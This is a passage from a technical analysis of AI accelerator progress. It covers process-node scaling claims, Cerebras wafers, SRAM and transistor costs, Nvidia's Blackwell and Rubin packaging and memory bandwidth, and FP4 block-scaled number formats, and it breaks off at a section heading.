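The problem is worse for the 1.45× figure, which is for a 7 nm chip that still has a 12 nm chip's memory. On the real A100, BERT spent 73% of its time on compute-heavy work and 17% on bandwidth-heavy work. With those shares, the same formula and scaling assumptions give about 2.5× for the move from 7 nm to 3 nm.

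The shares are also somewhat uncertain, because the formula requires the shares of time on the old chip, but 0.64 is an estimate for a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100. The V100 is a better starting point, since TSMC made it on a 12 nm version of its 16 nm node. Using shares measured on the V100, the speedup is 3.2× for BERT, close to the published figure, and 4.5× for the speech model, so 2.9× is not a ceiling for all neural networks.

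The assumed clock speed is wrong in the other direction. Davies and Sankaralingam write that they hold frequency constant, but the 14.5× figure includes a clock more than twice as fast. Their table of scaling factors implies that 5 nm circuits can run almost twice as fast as 12 nm ones, but the H100's clock is only 16% faster than the V100's. The scaling equations they cite date from 2017 and cover nodes down to 7 nm, so the figures for smaller nodes appear to be extrapolations.

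Power consumption makes a doubled clock even less plausible. In the same table, the power of a given circuit falls to 0.43 of its 12 nm level. If that figure assumes a constant clock, a die with 6.7 times as many circuits would draw nearly three times as much power even without a faster clock.

Without the clock gain, the estimated improvement from moving from 12 nm to 3 nm falls from 2.9× to 2.5×. The drop is small because memory is already the main limit. If both chips have doubled memory bandwidth, the improvement falls from 4.1× to 3.3×. The 3.3× figure seems a more realistic estimate of what the move is worth to a designer, although the doubling is arbitrary. It may still be too high, because an operation counts as compute-heavy if it uses as little as 20% of the matrix units' capacity, and many such operations probably wouldn't speed up in proportion to the number of units.

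### A better design on the old node

Davies and Sankaralingam also argue that good design can make up for an old node. They designed Galileo, a 12 nm chip with a grid of small cores, each with a simple processor, a wide arithmetic unit and a slice of memory. The hardware sends data to the cores before they request it, and one transmission can serve many cores. A GPU spends more area and energy moving numbers in and out of its registers and main memory.

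One version, the G7, is sized to match the A100's peak speed. It would need 498 square millimetres, compared with more than 800 for the A100, and two stacks of HBM instead of five. Across the MLPerf models, it was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training, with six to seven times the energy efficiency. A larger version, the G5, was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training.

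Nobody has built Galileo, so its speed comes from a software model that replays recorded sequences of operations, and its area and power come from estimation tools. The GPU figures are measurements or Nvidia's published results. A simulated chip has no defective cores or immature software, and Davies and Sankaralingam call software a significant hurdle. They also gave Galileo a 2.4 GHz clock, compared with 1.4 GHz for the GPUs. Their conclusion favours an approach that Sankaralingam had already pursued while working on Mozart, a specialized AI chip.

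Since the G7 and the A100 have almost the same peak speed, the G7's advantage must come from running closer to that peak. Large language-model training runs already achieve 30–50% of peak on GPUs. Perfect utilization would only double the speed of a run at 50%, which is less than the 2.2× gain. MLPerf includes smaller models that leave more of a GPU idle.

The G5 shows the limits of using better design in place of a smaller node. It would have had to exceed the reticle limit to match the H100's peak. At 830 square millimetres, it reaches 590 trillion FP16 operations per second, compared with the 756 trillion listed for the H100, which is the figure for a slower version of that chip. The H100 also beats the G5 in training BERT, where it benefits from FP8, though a 12 nm chip could use FP8 too. Galileo's designers could also move the G5 to 5 nm. The comparison is good evidence that Nvidia's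 designs had room for improvement at the time, but weaker evidence that the node had become unimportant.

### Cerebras's wafers

TSMC prints many identical dies on a 300-millimetre silicon wafer, and other companies cut them apart. Cerebras keeps 84 of them together in a 12-by-7 grid, connects them with wires across the gaps, and uses the whole square as one chip. Every generation of the chip has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, equal to about 57 H100 dies. No one produces larger wafers commercially, so Cerebras can only make its chip faster by changing the node, the design or the clock speed.

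| Chip | Node | Transistors, trillion | Cores | On-chip memory, GB | Peak dense FP16, thousand trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 (2019) | 16 nm | 1.2 | 400,000 | 18 | about 2.6 |
| WSE-2 (2021) | 7 nm | 2.6 | 850,000 | 40 | 7.5 |
| WSE-3 (2024) | 5 nm | 4.0 | 900,000 | 44 | 12.5–15.6 |
| WSE-3 Turbo (2026) | 5 nm | 4.0 | 900,000 | 44 | 25–31 |

Some figures in the last column are inferred. Cerebras advertises sparse speeds of 125 for the WSE-3 and 250 for the Turbo. It has disclosed no dense equivalent for the WSE-3, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the sparse speed by eight to estimate the dense one. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives a dense speed for the Turbo that implies dividing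 by ten. The first chip's peak is inferred from *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor*, by Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues (2020), which reports a speed of 0.86 thousand trillion on a physics problem, about a third of the maximum.

Cerebras's step from 16 nm to 7 nm is the closest thing to a controlled experiment, because the chip area and the width of the cores' arithmetic units stayed the same. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* lists 2.17 times as many transistors, 2.13 times as many cores and 2.22 times as much memory. Peak speed rose about 2.9×. Rocki and colleagues counted 380,000 active cores on the first chip, so the number of active cores rose 2.2×. That leaves about 1.3× for the clock, which agrees well with TSMC's statement that 7 nm is up to 30% faster than 16 nm. System power rose from 20 to 23 kilowatts.

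The scaling factors in *Defying Moore* imply 2.9 times as many circuits and a clock 1.7 times as fast, or 4.9× in all. Cerebras got little more than half of that, which is another reason to distrust the 14.5× for compute-heavy work.

The design also changed between the 7 nm WSE-2 and the 5 nm WSE-3. Cerebras raised the number of cores by only 6%, but according to The Next Platform, a trade publication, it made each core's arithmetic unit eight numbers wide instead of four. The Next Platform estimates that this let each core do about 1.8 times as much work and that the clock rose by perhaps 5%. Cerebras (2024) says that the WSE-3 has twice the performance of the WSE-2 for the same power and price. On a log scale, the wider units would account for about 85% of that doubling. But the wider units needed more transistors, and the new node fit 1.4 trillion more in the same area.

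The WSE-3 Turbo, which Cerebras introduced in August 2026, is faster than the WSE-3 without using a new node. The two chips have the same transistors, cores and memory. Cerebras says the Turbo delivers twice as much power to the wafer by placing the power supply half a millimetre from the chip, compared with about 50 millimetres on a typical GPU board. The extra power allows a faster clock, which The Next Web reports as 2.8 GHz, up from about 1.4 GHz. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect performance per watt to improve slightly at best.

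So engineers got at least as much speedup from power delivery and cooling as from the previous change of node. This raised electricity costs by a similar amount, and they can't repeat it many times. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that Cerebras plans its next system, the CS-5, for 2027 and will move to newer wafers.

The wafers also show that chips on the same node can differ widely in arithmetic speed per unit area. The H100 and the WSE-3 both use 5 nm transistors, but the H100 does about 3.6 times as many dense FP16 operations per second per square millimetre, even using the higher of the two estimates for the WSE-3's dense speed. Cerebras devotes half of its chips' area to memory, which makes them very fast at generating text one token at a time but slower at arithmetic for their size.

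### Memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

The on-chip memory in these wafers is static random-access memory (SRAM), which normally stores each bit in six transistors. Other AI chips use smaller amounts of it to hold data close to the arithmetic units. Cerebras's SRAM capacity grew 2.2× from 16 nm to 7 nm but only 10% from 7 nm to 5 nm. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that "SRAM scaling is dead".

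The 10% increase in memory overstates the slowdown at that step, because Cerebras also chose to use most of the new transistors for things other than memory. The extra 4 GB takes about 0.2 trillion transistors, a seventh of the 1.4 trillion added. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 to 0.021 square micrometres between the two nodes, so the area that held 40 GB could have held about 51 GB.

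The evidence is much stronger after 5 nm. WikiChip Fuse's conference report *IEDM 2022* (2022) puts the SRAM cell on N3E, TSMC's second version of 3 nm, at 0.021 square micrometres, the same as on N5, the 5 nm node. The cell on the first version of 3 nm was about 5% smaller. Over the same step, density outside SRAM improved by 1.6–1.7×, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*.

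SRAM density rises again at TSMC's 2 nm node, N2. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, 10% more than on the previous node. The cell is still 0.021 square micrometres, and the gain came from shrinking the circuits around the cells. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a smaller cell, 0.0175 square micrometres, but about the same density. The larger cell is more likely, because Lapedus draws on TSMC's more detailed conference presentation. Either way, a 10% gain per node is much smaller than the doubling Cerebras got between 16 nm and 7 nm.

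This greatly reduces the value of a new node for a chip with a lot of memory. Suppose half of a 5 nm die is SRAM and half is logic, and at 3 nm the logic becomes 1.65 times as dense while the SRAM doesn't shrink. The same design needs 80% of its old area, so its density rises by only 1.25×. For its 6.7× figure, *Defying Moore* applies a single factor to the whole compute area, including the memory.

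If SRAM gains nothing from the newest node, designers can partly work around the problem by making it separately and stacking it on the processor. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to do this with the LP40, a chip based on technology from Groq, which also makes chips that rely on SRAM. Cerebras is exploring stacked memory too, but its chip is a whole wafer, and bonding a second wafer to it is harder because heat makes such large pieces expand and strain against each other.

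### The cost of a transistor

A denser node can fail to make transistors cheaper if the wafer's price rises as fast as the number of transistors on it. *Defying Moore* includes estimates of both, relative to 12 nm:

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cost per transistor, as published | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
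| Wafer price × area | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The published cost per transistor falls by 38% from 12 nm to 7 nm, by 16% from 7 nm to 5 nm, and by only 4% from 5 nm to 3 nm. But multiplying the table's wafer prices by its areas gives a fall of about 20% from 5 nm to 3 nm. The two sets of figures probably come from different sources. For the published costs, Davies and Sankaralingam appear to rely on an April 2019 news article about Apple's future chips, which appeared before TSMC had released any 5 nm or 3 nm products to check it against.

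A later estimate falls between the two. SemiAnalysis estimated that the first version of 3 nm increased density by about 56% and cost per wafer by about 35%. This makes each transistor about 13% cheaper, which SemiAnalysis called the weakest improvement for a major node in more than 50 years.

That figure is for logic. If SRAM cells don't shrink, a die that was half memory at 5 nm would cost about 11% more per transistor at 3 nm. At these prices, moving to 3 nm lowers the cost per transistor only if memory and other circuits that don't shrink fill less than about 28% of the 5 nm die.

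TSMC also quotes density for whole chips, with a typical mixture of logic, memory and other circuits. Tom's Hardware lists the gains for its newest nodes:

| Node | Compared with | Gain in chip density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E, 3 nm | N5, 5 nm | 1.3× | late 2023 |
| N2, 2 nm | N3E | 1.15× | second half of 2025 |
| A16, 1.6 nm | N2P, an improved N2 | 1.07–1.10× | second half of 2026 (planned) |

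Together these steps multiply density by about 1.6. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020, so the density of a typical chip has grown by about 8% a year since then. The historical pace of doubling every two years would have multiplied it by 8. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, also plotted the number of transistors on ordinary processors through 2025 and found it falling behind the historical pace. A plateau in the early 2030s would therefore remove much less annual growth in density than that pace suggests.

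These gains are small enough that a modest rise in wafer prices would also make each transistor more expensive. On a typical chip, this would happen if an N2 wafer cost over 15% more than an N3E wafer, or if an A16 wafer cost 7–10% more than an N2P wafer.

Silicon, however, is a small part of an AI system's cost. Xie and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that a 5 nm wafer costs around $20,000. If the 35% premium still holds, a 3 nm wafer costs about $27,000. A Cerebras CS-3 system contains one whole 5 nm wafer, and its parts cost about $450,000, including a separate memory server. The basic wafer therefore accounts for less than 5% of the parts cost. Power delivery, cooling, custom masks and ordinary memory make up much of the rest.

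At the same wafer price, transistors on the WSE-3 cost $5 per billion. At that rate, the 80 billion on an H100 would cost $400. Even if two out of three H100 dies were defective, the silicon in each working one would cost about $1,200, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $34,000 for the price of the chip. A 10% rise in the cost per transistor would then add about $120.

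## Larger packages from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin

The silicon in Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 costs perhaps $1,200 of its $34,000 price, so one obvious way to make a faster chip is to use more silicon. Nvidia did this in 2024 with the Blackwell-generation B200, which joins two large dies in one package. TSMC makes both chips on variants of its 5 nm node, so comparing them shows how much faster a chip can become with almost no help from smaller transistors. Rubin, which followed in 2026, also has two large dies but uses a 3 nm node.

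| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node family | 5 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors, billion | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Dense FP16, trillion FLOP/s | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Dense FP8, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| Dense FP4, trillion FLOP/s | none | 9,000 | 35,000 |
| HBM, GB | 80 | 180 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth, trillion bytes/s | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
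| Link to other GPUs, trillion bytes/s | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |

The Rubin speeds are those Nvidia listed in late November 2026. In July, Nvidia still listed 22 trillion bytes per second for the memory and 3.6 trillion for the link. The B200's FP4 speed and memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Nvidia also sells a slightly faster version of the B200 in racks of 72 chips. That version reaches 10,000 trillion operations per second in dense FP4 and 2,500 trillion in dense FP16.

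### Two dies and half the bits

From dense FP8 on the H100 to dense FP4 on the B200, peak speed rose about 4.5×:

9,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2 (dies) × 2 (half the bits) × 1.14 (each die)

On a log scale, the second die and the shorter number formats each account for 46% of the gain, and Nvidia's other changes to the die account for 8%. For the faster version of the B200, those other changes contribute a factor of 1.26×, or 14% of the gain.

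Even a 1.14× gain is modest given that each B200 die has 104 billion transistors, 30% more than the H100. Nvidia describes its dies as limited by the reticle but doesn't publish their exact area. If each fills the full 858 square millimetres the reticle allows, transistor density rose by about 23%, and by more if the dies are smaller. Variants of the same process node usually differ in density by only a few percent, so most of the increase probably came from Nvidia's layout or from a different mix of circuits.

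For growth in training compute, one B200 is best compared with two H100s, because both have two large dies. The two H100s do 3,958 trillion dense FP8 operations per second and the B200 does 4,500 trillion, only 14% more. If Nvidia had sold the B200's two dies separately, an analyst would have counted the second one as growth in the number of chips. FP4 doubles the B200's throughput only for developers whose models tolerate four-bit numbers, and models tolerate them more easily in inference than in training.

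### Why a die cannot simply grow

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask, called a reticle, onto a small part of the wafer, then moves the wafer and repeats. Its optics can form a sharp image only within a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, which limits a die to 858 square millimetres. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, or 95% of the limit. ASML's newest machines print finer details but expose only half that area at a time, so the limit would be lower if chipmakers used them for their largest dies.

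Defects would make very large dies expensive even without this limit. A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin the circuit around it, and a larger die is more likely to contain such a flaw. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

With an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield falls quickly:

| Die area, mm² | Share without defects | Wafer area used per good die, mm² |
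|---|---|---|
| 407 | 67% | 611 |
| 814 | 44% | 1,837 |
| 1,628 | 20% | 8,292 |

Making one working die twice the size of the H100's would therefore take about 4.5 times as much wafer area. Making two separate dies takes only twice as much, because the chipmaker can test dies before joining them and use only the good ones. Real losses are smaller than the table implies, since designers include spare cores and switch off faulty ones, but the cost still rises faster than the area.

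Del Sozzo and colleagues mention better yields as a benefit of building a chip from several smaller dies. Nvidia gained little of this benefit because it kept each die near the size limit. It used packaging to get more area, and the silicon it needed grew roughly in proportion.

The difficulty is making two dies behave as one. Nvidia sold boards with two GPUs, including the K80, as early as the 2010s, but the GPUs communicated through a fairly slow switch on the board. In advanced packaging, the dies sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin sheet with dense wiring that connects them to each other and to the HBM. The interposer is larger than the reticle limit, but its wires are much coarser than transistor features, so TSMC can print it in several exposures that join at the edges. A cheaper approach puts small silicon bridges only where two dies meet and uses other materials for the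 rest.

TSMC calls this family of packages CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". The wires between dies are so short and numerous that the link uses little energy per bit. Software can treat the B200's two dies as a single GPU.

### Rubin and the newer node

Rubin's dense speed is 3.5× Blackwell's, and its sparse speed is 2.5× Blackwell's. When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, it said the chip was five times as fast as Blackwell at inference. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives the two speeds as 50,000 and 10,000 trillion operations per second, but Nvidia's specifications list the 50,000 as a sparse speed, while the 10,000 is Blackwell's dense speed.

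Rubin's sparse speed may be easier to reach than Blackwell's. Nvidia says that Rubin can automatically put intermediate results into the required pattern of zeros during attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Developers then don't have to remove weights and retrain the model, but this speeds up only part of the work.

How much of Rubin's gain came from the extra transistors depends heavily on the number format. The table compares it with the faster version of the B200:

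| | Dense FP16 | Dense FP8 or FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 1.6× | 3.5× |
| Number of transistors | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Clock speed and work per transistor per cycle | 1.0× | 2.2× |
| Log share of the transistors | about 100% | 38% |

Rubin's FP16 speed has grown only in proportion to its transistor count. For shorter number formats, Nvidia also widened the matrix units so that each does twice as much work per cycle. Rubin is therefore more than four times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, compared with twice as fast for the B200. Nvidia has given up speed in some other formats. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's rate.

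The increase in transistors also overstates the effect of the node. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* identifies Rubin's node as N3P, an improved version of N3E, and TSMC says a typical chip is 1.3 times as dense on N3E as on its original 5 nm node. Part of the difference may come from extra silicon. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists two input/output dies beside the two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, which matches Nvidia's count of twelve chips per GPU. Input and output circuits shrink little on a new node, so moving them to separate dies leaves more room on the compute dies for logic that does shrink.

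If density rose only 1.3×, the node would account for about 21% of the FP4 gain on a log scale, instead of 38%. But the wider matrix units also need room, so Nvidia would probably have lost more than a fifth of the gain by staying at 5 nm with the same two dies. It could have made up for the lost transistors by adding a third compute die, if TSMC could make a larger package.

### How large packages can become

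TSMC measures packages in multiples of the reticle limit. According to 凤凰网's *良率99% 台积电5.5倍光罩CoWoS封装技术量产* (2026), a Chinese news report, the first CoWoS packages for AI chips had an area of 1.6 reticles in 2016. By August 2026, TSMC had increased the size of packages in volume production from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles, or about 4,700 square millimetres. A package of that size has room for 12 stacks of HBM4, the type of memory that Rubin uses. TSMC plans to reach 14 reticles in 2029, or about 12,000 square millimetres, with room for at least 16 stacks.

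Package area grew about 13% a year from 2016 to 2026, and the plan for 2029 requires 37% a year. The transistor density of a typical TSMC chip has grown about 8% a year since 2020. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, larger packages will add far more transistors per chip in the next few years than smaller transistors will.

Memory takes up much of this area, so not all of it can do arithmetic. Two dies at the reticle limit fill only about 60% of a 3.3-reticle package. But Nvidia has already planned some of the growth. In March 2025 it presented Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, as a package with four reticle-sized dies, due in the second half of 2027. Nvidia said the package would perform 100,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, twice Rubin's headline speed from twice as many dies. Another generation, Feynman, would follow in 2028. If Nvidia keeps to its plan for Rubin Ultra, almost the whole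 gain in peak speed will come from area.

TSMC also has a technology that uses a whole wafer as the package. *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (Shilov, 2026) reports that this technology can scale to 58 very large dies. If each die were at the reticle limit, their total area would be about 50,000 square millimetres, slightly more than a Cerebras wafer. TSMC could test these dies before assembly, while Cerebras has to work around any defects in its wafer.

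Heat and mechanical stress are the main obstacles to making packages larger. The silicon and the resin board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm up, which warps the package, and larger packages warp more. The industry may switch to glass boards, which are stiffer, but this requires new manufacturing methods. *台灣3DIC先進封裝聯盟 圓形轉方形趨勢*, a September 2026 report by 三立新聞網 on Taiwan's packaging industry, lists warping, cost and yield among six problems that companies plan to address between 2026 and 2028.

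Packaging yields have remained high so far. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported yields above 98% in May, and TSMC said in August that yields for the 5.5-reticle packages were also above 98% for most customers. These figures cover assembly, after TSMC has discarded faulty dies. A failed package can waste every good die and memory stack inside it, so even a 2% loss becomes more expensive as packages grow.

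### What memory bandwidth adds

Packaging also allows faster memory, a benefit that peak FLOP/s doesn't measure. HBM has to sit right beside a die because each stack connects through more than a thousand wires, so the number of stacks depends on the length of the die's edges. Doubling both sides of a die would quadruple its area but only double its edge length, so a chipmaker that could print larger dies would still have trouble supplying them with data. Two dies side by side have more free edge than one, and the B200 has eight stacks, compared with five active ones on the H100.

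Rubin also has eight stacks, so its faster memory did not come from a larger package. Nvidia credits HBM4, which has twice as many data wires per stack as the previous generation, along with a new memory controller.

The H200, an intermediate chip from 2024, shows the effect of memory alone. It uses the same die as the H100, according to *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of notes on chip performance, but its memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes per second instead of 3.35 trillion. Its peak FLOP/s is the same. Suppose each chip runs a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits for one user. The weights take up 16 billion bytes, and the chip has to read all of them for every token:

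H100: 3,350 ÷ 16 ≈ 210 tokens per second at most

H200: 4,800 ÷ 16 = 300 tokens per second at most

The arithmetic would take an H100 only about 0.02 milliseconds per token, compared with nearly 5 milliseconds for reading from memory. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would not noticeably speed up this task.

Memory kept up with arithmetic from the H100 to the B200, if one counts numbers instead of bytes. A byte holds one FP8 number but two FP4 numbers:

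| | H100, FP8 | B200, FP4 | Rubin, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense operations per second, trillion | 1,979 | 9,000 | 35,000 |
| Numbers read per second, trillion | 3.35 | 16 | 38.4 |
| Operations needed per number read | 590 | 560 | 910 |

The last row shows how many operations a chip must do with each number it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. This figure fell slightly on the B200 and then rose by more than 60% on Rubin. Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast as the B200's, but its matrix units improved even more. *Memory-Bound Inference* gives 1.5–1.8× as the typical increase in memory speed for one generation. On tasks limited by memory speed, Rubin will therefore be further from its peak arithmetic speed than the B200.

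### Links across a rack

Large models need many chips at once. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB, not counting any user data, while a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. The chips must exchange intermediate results for every token, which Nvidia's GPUs do over NVLink. NVLink joined eight GPUs in a standard Hopper server and joins 72 in Blackwell and Rubin racks.

A Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, and its NVLink connections can carry 216 TB per second. Each GPU's link within the rack is nearly seven times as fast as its connection to the outside network. A group of 72 chips can therefore divide work that would run too slowly over ordinary networking.

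Mixture-of-experts models benefit most. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. When an operator spreads the experts over 72 chips, each chip stores and reads fewer weights. Each chip also receives tokens from many more users, so it uses an expert's weights for more tokens each time it reads them. This requires constant traffic between chips, which fast links make practical.

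Training benefits too, but probably less. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters in one month using a quarter as many GPUs as a Blackwell rack system would need. Dense FP4 speed rose 3.5×, so if both systems train in FP4, memory, links and software need to add only another 1.14×. For inference, Nvidia promises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt, far more than the gain in peak speed. These are a vendor's figures for chosen tasks, but the contrast is consistent with memory limiting inference more than training.

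### Counting inference capacity

Epoch AI has tried to measure this difference across the whole industry. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index combines a chip's FLOP/s with its memory and its communication with other chips. It expresses each chip's performance as a multiple of the GB300, a Blackwell system, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

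In a second analysis, Epoch AI combined the index with its estimates of chip sales. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6×. Agentic inference means running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and often must keep a long history in memory.

Dividing the two figures gives a gain of about 1.8× not captured by 8-bit FLOP/s, or 37% of the growth on a log scale. Memory bandwidth and rack-scale links probably explain much of it, but shorter number formats could also contribute, because 8-bit FLOP/s does not include the gains from FP4. The 1.8× is therefore an upper estimate of what packaging and links added, unless they also helped raise the 8-bit figure, as the B200's second die did.

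A single score also doesn't show the tradeoff operators face between speed and cost. Erdil (2025) modeled this tradeoff for Epoch AI in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. For each token speed, the model searches for the cheapest way to divide a language model among chips and the best number of users to serve together, given limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delays. The result is a curve of speed against cost for each chip, and two chips can rank differently at different speeds.

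In tests, a Vera Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Total output therefore varied by a factor of about 60 with no change in peak FLOP/s. An index for agentic work has to be based on some point between these extremes, so the 4.6× figure would probably be different for another kind of inference.

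### The cost of more silicon

Larger packages increase speed per chip more than speed per dollar. If a package with two dies costs twice as much as a package with one, a buyer with a fixed budget gets no more computing speed, apart from any savings on servers and cables. It is hard to do much better than this because larger packages also need more memory, which is the most expensive component. The B200 has 2.25 times as much HBM as the H100 and is 2.27 times as fast in FP8. Epoch AI finds that speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, while speed per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every 2.5 years.

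The same is true of power, though to a lesser degree. The H100 draws up to 700 watts and the B200 about 1,000, so FP8 speed rose 2.27× but FP8 speed per watt rose only 1.6×, which is still a gain without a new node. Each B200 die gets only 500 watts, but a designer can save energy by spreading work over more transistors and running them at a lower voltage. This works only until the voltage becomes too low for the transistors to switch reliably.

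A data centre's power supply limits how many GPUs it can run. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts for each, including processors, networking and cooling. This assumes power-management software that Nvidia says can fit in up to 40% more GPUs by running them at more efficient settings. Without it, each GPU might need 3,500 watts. If Rubin Ultra's four dies drew twice as much power as Rubin's two, the same site could hold only half as many packages, and its total peak speed would not change.

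## Training models with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Shorter numbers let the same silicon do more operations per second, which helps when a site has no room or power for more. Dally credits them with a factor of 16 in Nvidia's thousandfold gain from 2012 to 2022, and the B200 and Rubin reach their highest speeds in FP4. Training benefits only if models learn about as much from each operation as they do with longer numbers.

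### Why each halving roughly doubles the speed

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. It has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a significand that holds its digits. To multiply two numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their significands. Multiplying the significands takes most of the circuitry. Each bit of one significand must be combined with each bit of the other, so the area and energy required grow roughly with the square of the significand's length.

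| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Pairs of bits to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The significand includes a leading 1 that the chip doesn't need to store. BF16, a 16-bit format with the same range as FP32 but fewer digits, became the usual choice for training language models. The FP8 in the table is the more precise of two common versions.

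By this count, an FP8 multiplier needs about an eighth of the circuitry of an FP16 one, but chips usually run FP8 only twice as fast. One reason is the limit on how many numbers the wires can carry. Another is that matrix units add up the products in a longer format, normally FP32, and those adders don't shrink when the inputs do.

The speedup also depends on which formats a chip's designer favours. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 6-bit numbers take less memory than 8-bit ones but run no faster. In 2023, Epoch AI found that AI chips were on average about 8× as fast with FP16 in matrix units as with FP32, 13× as fast with 8-bit integers and 18× as fast with 4-bit integers. These averages cover different sets of chips, but they imply gains of only 1.6× from going from 16 bits to 8 and 1.4× from going from 8 bits to 4.

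### Rounding error and range

FP4 can represent only zero and seven sizes of number, each positive or negative: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The table shows what happens to 2.7, and to the same digits at a smaller and a larger scale:

| Original | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2.699 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 0.027 | 0.02699 | 0.0273 | 0 |
| 2,700 | 2,700 | 448 | 6 |

The first row shows rounding error, which is 0.03% in FP16, 2% in FP8 and 11% in FP4. The other rows show the limits of each format's range. In FP4, 0.027 rounds to 0, and 2,700 becomes 6, the largest number the format can represent. Many of the numbers in a neural network are far smaller than 0.5, the smallest positive number in FP4, so a chip must scale them into range before using FP4.

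### Sharing a scale within a block

Block scaling solves much of this problem by giving each small group of numbers its own multiplier. MXFP4, an industry standard, works in four steps:

1. Take a block of 32 neighbouring numbers and find the largest, ignoring signs.
2. Divide it by 6, the largest FP4 value, to get a scale for the block.
3. Round the scale to a power of two, usually upward, and store it in 8 bits.
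4. Divide all 32 numbers by the scale and round each to an FP4 value.

When it multiplies two blocks, the matrix unit adds up the products of the 4-bit numbers and then multiplies the total by both scales.

Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers and stores each block's scale in FP8, which can represent values between the powers of two. Because FP8 has a narrow range, NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole array. Including the block scales, MXFP4 averages 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 averages 4.5.

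Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.027 and the largest in the whole array is 0.1. The ideal block scale is 0.027 ÷ 6 = 0.0045. MXFP4 has to round this up to 1/128, or about 0.0078, while NVFP4 can store 0.00446. Three numbers from the block then become:

| Original | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 0.0234 | 0.0268 |
| 0.010 | 0.0117 | 0.0089 |
| 0.002 | 0.0039 | 0.0022 |

MXFP4 does badly here because its scale is too large, so no number in the block reaches the FP4 values 4 or 6. If the largest number were 0.046, the two formats would round almost identically. NVFP4 stores the largest number in every block almost as accurately as FP8 would.

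Training in FP4 is also difficult because rounding can erase small gradients, which the backward pass calculates to determine how much to change each weight. Suppose a gradient is 0.2 after scaling. Rounding to the nearest FP4 value gives 0 every time, so small but consistent gradients would never change the weight. Stochastic rounding instead gives 0.5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. Single values become less accurate, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

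### Nvidia's test on 10 trillion tokens

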